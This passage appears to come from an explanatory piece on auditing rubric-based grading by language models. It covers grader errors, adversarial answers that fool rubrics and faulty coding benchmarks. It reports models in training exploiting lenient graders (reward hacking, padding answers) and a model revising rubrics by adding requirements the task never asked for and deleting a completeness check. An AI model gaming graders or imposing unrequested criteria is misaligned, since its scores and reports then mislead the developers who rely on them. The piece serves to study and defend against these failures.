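Better evidence came from a simulated student. Before they let real students use the system, Challen and Zilles had tested it with 11 simulated ones, played by a language model, on a topic they had invented so that the "ignorant" students couldn't know anything about it. All 11 got the expected grades, and the system passed 619 automatic checks. After the audit, they added a simulated student who knows everything but volunteers nothing. Under the exam's rule she should get at most "Satisfactory", but the deployed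 system gave her "Excellent". Anyone could tell from the rule that this was wrong, without judging the quality of an answer. The earlier tests had missed the fault because none of the 11 students behaved this way.

### Checking the passages a grader relies on

An auditor can also ask the model to quote the passage that earns each point, and then read it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied 53,447 cases in which a model grader credited a criterion and three stronger models all disagreed, and found three patterns, each accounting for roughly a third of the cases.

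| What the grader did | Share of cases | What it would look like in the lottery script |
|---|---|---|
| Credited part of what the criterion requires | 36.0% | The student states the main objection but doesn't answer it |
| Credited something the answer doesn't say | 34.6% | The grader assumes that she saw why the lack of payment matters |
| Credited something merely similar | 29.4% | She discusses promises in general, not whether A meant to be bound by this one |

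A careful reader can catch all three by comparing the criterion with the passage. Wrongly withheld points are harder to find because there is no passage to quote, so the auditor has to read the whole script. Fortunately, weak graders seem to err mostly by giving too much credit. On the science questions that Mahmoud and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 19.8 percent of its verdicts and wrongly withheld it in 4.4 percent, as judged by the majority of the stronger models.

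A quotation, like any reason written after a score, may not show why the model gave the point, but the student can use it to see which sentence to argue about.

### Can a bad answer fool the rubric?

So far the audits mostly test the grader. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) audits the rubric instead: it holds the model fixed and examines how it grades with each rubric. It tests general rubrics, which apply to many different requests, on four axes.

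| Axis | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Structural adequacy | Is each criterion clear, checkable and about one thing? | Three models vote on five properties of each criterion |
| Reliability | Do the scores stay the same? | Other models apply the rubric, the same model repeats its grading, and someone rewords the criteria |
| Preference fit | Does the rubric reflect what people prefer? | A model uses it to guess which of two answers people chose |
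| Adversarial robustness | Can a bad answer score highly? | One model writes answers that exploit the criteria, and another checks whether the high-scoring ones are really bad |

Roy and colleagues compared six methods of producing rubrics on four sets of human preferences. No method was best on every measure, and the one whose rubrics led to the closest agreement between models (an alpha of .58) was not the hardest to fool. If a rubric requires only that answers be "helpful, factual, and clear", graders can all give the same score to a fluent answer that wrongly states a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30 days.

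They then had a model repair the weak criteria, for example by adding a cap on the score or a clause about what not to reward. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.4 to 36.0 percent, while alpha barely changed (.531 to .519).

The success rate also depends on the model that decides which attacks count. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. An honest reply has to say so. One question asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, though the documents report no trials of prevention. A model-written rubric gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", on the ground that no trials had taken place. Under that rubric, an answer claiming 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

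Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such questions, and attacks succeeded against 8 to 26 percent of the rubrics, depending on the model. Qin and colleagues then took 45 rubrics for harder questions and changed only the setup used to decide whether the high-scoring answer was dishonest, keeping the rubrics, answers and scores fixed. The success rates with the three setups were 33, 76 and 67 percent.

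So an audit that uses a model as its final judge has its own problem with graders. All three setups rejected the 15 answers that the most lenient one rejected, which makes those cases fairly convincing. A reader can also recognize some errors without an answer key, such as treating a probability as zero because there have been no trials. An office that runs such an audit should say which model made the final decision and have a person read a sample of the disputed answers.

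### When a model revises the rubric

After an audit, an office may want a model to fix the rubric's gaps and ambiguities. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested this on reports about security problems in invented computer systems. They had planted the problems themselves, so they knew which reports were correct. Their hand-written rubric had six yes-or-no checks per system, and a report had to pass all of them.

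The rubric initially passed 97 percent of the correct reports. After Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed and revised it four times, it passed 6 percent. In a second attempt, it passed 11 percent.

The model had gradually added its own requirements for a good report. Most of them called for advice on fixing the problems, which the task had never required. Such additions do more damage than they seem to, because every report has to pass every check. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5 percent of good reports, independently of one another, only about 60 percent of good reports pass all ten (0.95¹⁰).

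Drift can also make a rubric too lenient. A model had improved a second rubric by studying 36 reports labelled correct or flawed. One item in that rubric checked whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. Opus deleted this item for nearly every system, and in one change note called it "the vague completeness check". Before the revisions, the rubric caught every report that left out a problem the rubric's author hadn't foreseen. It caught only 25 percent of those reports after one series of revisions and 8 percent after another.

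A finding by Aich and colleagues may help explain why this happens. They planted known faults in expert rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault, if there was one. It recognised rubrics with no planted fault as sound only 18 percent of the time. Some of these rubrics may have had real faults, but a model that finds fault with four out of five of them will probably keep revising good ones.

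The model also couldn't find the problem by testing the rubric on reports it wrote itself. Asgari and colleagues had it write test reports for a rubric that passed only 6 percent of correct reports. The grader gave the intended verdict on at least 71 of the 72 test reports. The model had written its "good" reports to its own standard and included advice on repairs in them.

### A gate for revisions

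Asgari and colleagues contained the drift with a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change separately. The gate uses a record of which checks failed which reports. If three checks fail a flawed report, each gets a third of the credit. If only one check fails it, that check has a unique catch, because the report would have passed without it. Checks that fail a correct report share the blame in the same way.

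The gate blocks a change in any of these cases:

- It would delete a check that has a unique catch.
- It would add a check that fails a correct report, or one that fails more than half of all reports.
- It would rewrite a check so that it loses a unique catch or fails another correct report.
- It would delete or rewrite a check that came from a person or from labelled reports.

The last rule is necessary because there may be too few labelled examples of a rare flaw to show that a check for it is useful. When the researchers left it out, the gate let models delete the check for unforeseen problems. With all the rules, 9 of 10 series of revisions stayed within 5 points of where they started. In the tenth, a model rewrote the check so heavily that the gate treated it as a new one, and the share of correct reports passed fell from 75 to 58 percent.

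An essay exam has no planted flaws, so the labels would have to come from examiners. The gate would then stop a model from moving the rubric away from the examiners' standard, even if that standard was bad. All the models that revised rubrics or graded reports came from one company, so other models may drift differently. Allowing the model only to delete or merge checks was an easier precaution. It did no harm in the security task but had a drawback on one set of summaries, where merging made the checks stricter.

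How an office combines a rubric's checks can matter more than how the checks are worded. Under one rubric, 6 percent of correct reports passed when a report had to pass every check, and 69 percent passed when it could fail one.

### Tests that reject correct code

Computer code seems much easier to grade than an essay, because a program can run it and check the result. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies long used to compare models. In each task, the model must fix a real problem in a piece of software, and the fix is accepted only if it passes tests that the model can't see.

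OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, which one of its models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4 percent of those audited). That is about 16 percent of all 500 tasks, and the share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

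In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description. A programmer who solves the problem but gives the function another name fails for not reaching the one solution the examiner had in mind, which was also the lottery student's complaint. In another task, the tests cover three problems, but the description mentions only one.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated pipeline with human review found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a group of engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were too lenient and passed incomplete fixes. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

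The best models had passed 80.3 percent of the tasks, or 587. If only 200 tasks were broken, 531 were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed requirements missing from the descriptions, or memorized solutions in its training data. OpenAI found signs of memorization in the older set, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors thought almost impossible.

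An answer key therefore needs an audit as much as a rubric does. People wrote these tests to check one particular fix, and the tests became an answer key only when someone used them to grade other people's solutions.

The same risk arises when someone turns a rubric for prose into a program. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had models do this. The programs give the same answer the same score every time, and anyone can read their rules. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, a program can take off points for recommending amoxicillin without a warning. But a program that looks for certain words may miss a good answer that uses others. One program set a maximum of 20 points for accuracy, although its parts added up to only 19. The best programs beat a model that applied the written rubric, but that model was a weak baseline, because Mahmoud and colleagues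 found that what appears to be the same model credits far too much.

### When the score becomes a reward

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a grader gives each one a score, called a reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After thousands of rounds, the model has learned to produce the kinds of answers the grader scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

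Training on rubric scores can raise them. *RubricHub* (2026) presents a collection of about 110,000 rubrics and reports that a fairly small model trained with them, Qwen3-14B, scored 69.3 on HealthBench, higher than GPT-5. But HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so the result doesn't show that a doctor would prefer the trained model's answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues studied how much of such a gain is real. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, using rubrics from *RubricHub*. The rewards came from a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Three leading models from different companies, none of them used in the training, then checked the criteria on which the trained model had newly earned credit.

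With the weak grader, the share of new credit that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. The reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and didn't grow. These figures are conservative in one respect, because a credit counted as rejected only if all three members rejected it. The panel can also be wrong, but HealthBench, which relied on neither the panel nor the training graders, showed the same pattern. With the weak grader, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked early and later lost a quarter of its gain.

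Developers who can't afford three expensive graders may be able to use a cheaper warning sign. The researchers gave the trained model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. As long as that likelihood keeps rising relative to the likelihood with the rubric, the model is still learning to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. This measure stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's scores, whereas the weak grader's scores kept rising almost to the end of training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead plants known biases in a grader to see how a model comes to exploit them.

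A better grader doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that in the same experiments, graders with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of the questions, while graders without it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less concise and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, so the model could gain a lot by adding material and lose little by adding too much.

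The graders without a rubric were also models, and they may just favor shorter answers. Still, the result fits the tests with padded answers. Using a rubric that ignores padding does limited harm when grading existing work, but training on its scores teaches the model to pad.

### Which reading should the reward follow?

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with a rubric that has two defensible readings, as the Thai bar exam's scale did for a missing citation. The model has written two answers, P and Q. P scores very well under one reading and badly under the other, and Q scores fairly well under both.

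| | First reading | Second reading | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer P | .9 | .3 | .6 | .3 | .9 |
| Answer Q | .6 | .6 | .6 | .6 | .6 |

If the reward is the mean, P and Q tie, so training favours neither. Choosing a reading at random each time has the same effect in the long run. Q scores higher if the reward is the minimum, and P scores higher if it is the maximum.

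On the range view, taking the maximum is reasonable for a single exam script. If either reading is defensible, a .9 for P is a defensible score, and it seems harsh to hold the other reading against it. A rule that gives students the higher of two tied marks does something similar. But those students have already written their answers, while a model in training can try thousands and keep whatever scores well. If the most lenient reading always counts, the model learns to find that reading for each question and write for it. It will also learn to write for any reading that a careless grader wrongly treats as defensible, because one generous score is enough to set the maximum.

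The minimum removes that incentive, because the model has to satisfy both readings. But the strictest reading then determines the reward. If one reading requires the official conclusion, a well-argued answer that reaches another gets a low reward. The model may learn to write cautious answers that offend nobody, and a single mistaken reading can lower the reward for good work. Someone therefore has to remove indefensible readings before a developer uses the minimum.

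The mean avoids both extremes, but it hides the disagreement about P and depends on which readings the developer lists. If the developer adds a third reading that is close to the first and also gives P .9 and Q .6, P's mean rises to .7 and P wins, although nobody has learned anything new about either answer.

Developers make this choice even if they never write down two readings. *Autorubric* lets them combine several graders' yes-or-no verdicts by majority, by requiring every grader to say yes, or by accepting a single yes. Requiring unanimity takes the minimum of the verdicts, and accepting a single yes takes the maximum. A developer who accepts a single yes to be fair to unusual answers also rewards the model for any answer that fools just one grader.

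A developer who accepts a range of marks as defensible still has to decide which of them to reward in training. Where two readings of the rubric conflict, the developer can ask its author to choose between them and train on the resulting scores. If the author thinks both readings should stand, rewarding the lower score is safer than rewarding the higher one, provided that someone has checked the readings first. The developer can also leave such questions out of training and have people grade them. The model then learns less about contested questions, but it doesn't learn to exploit the disagreement.
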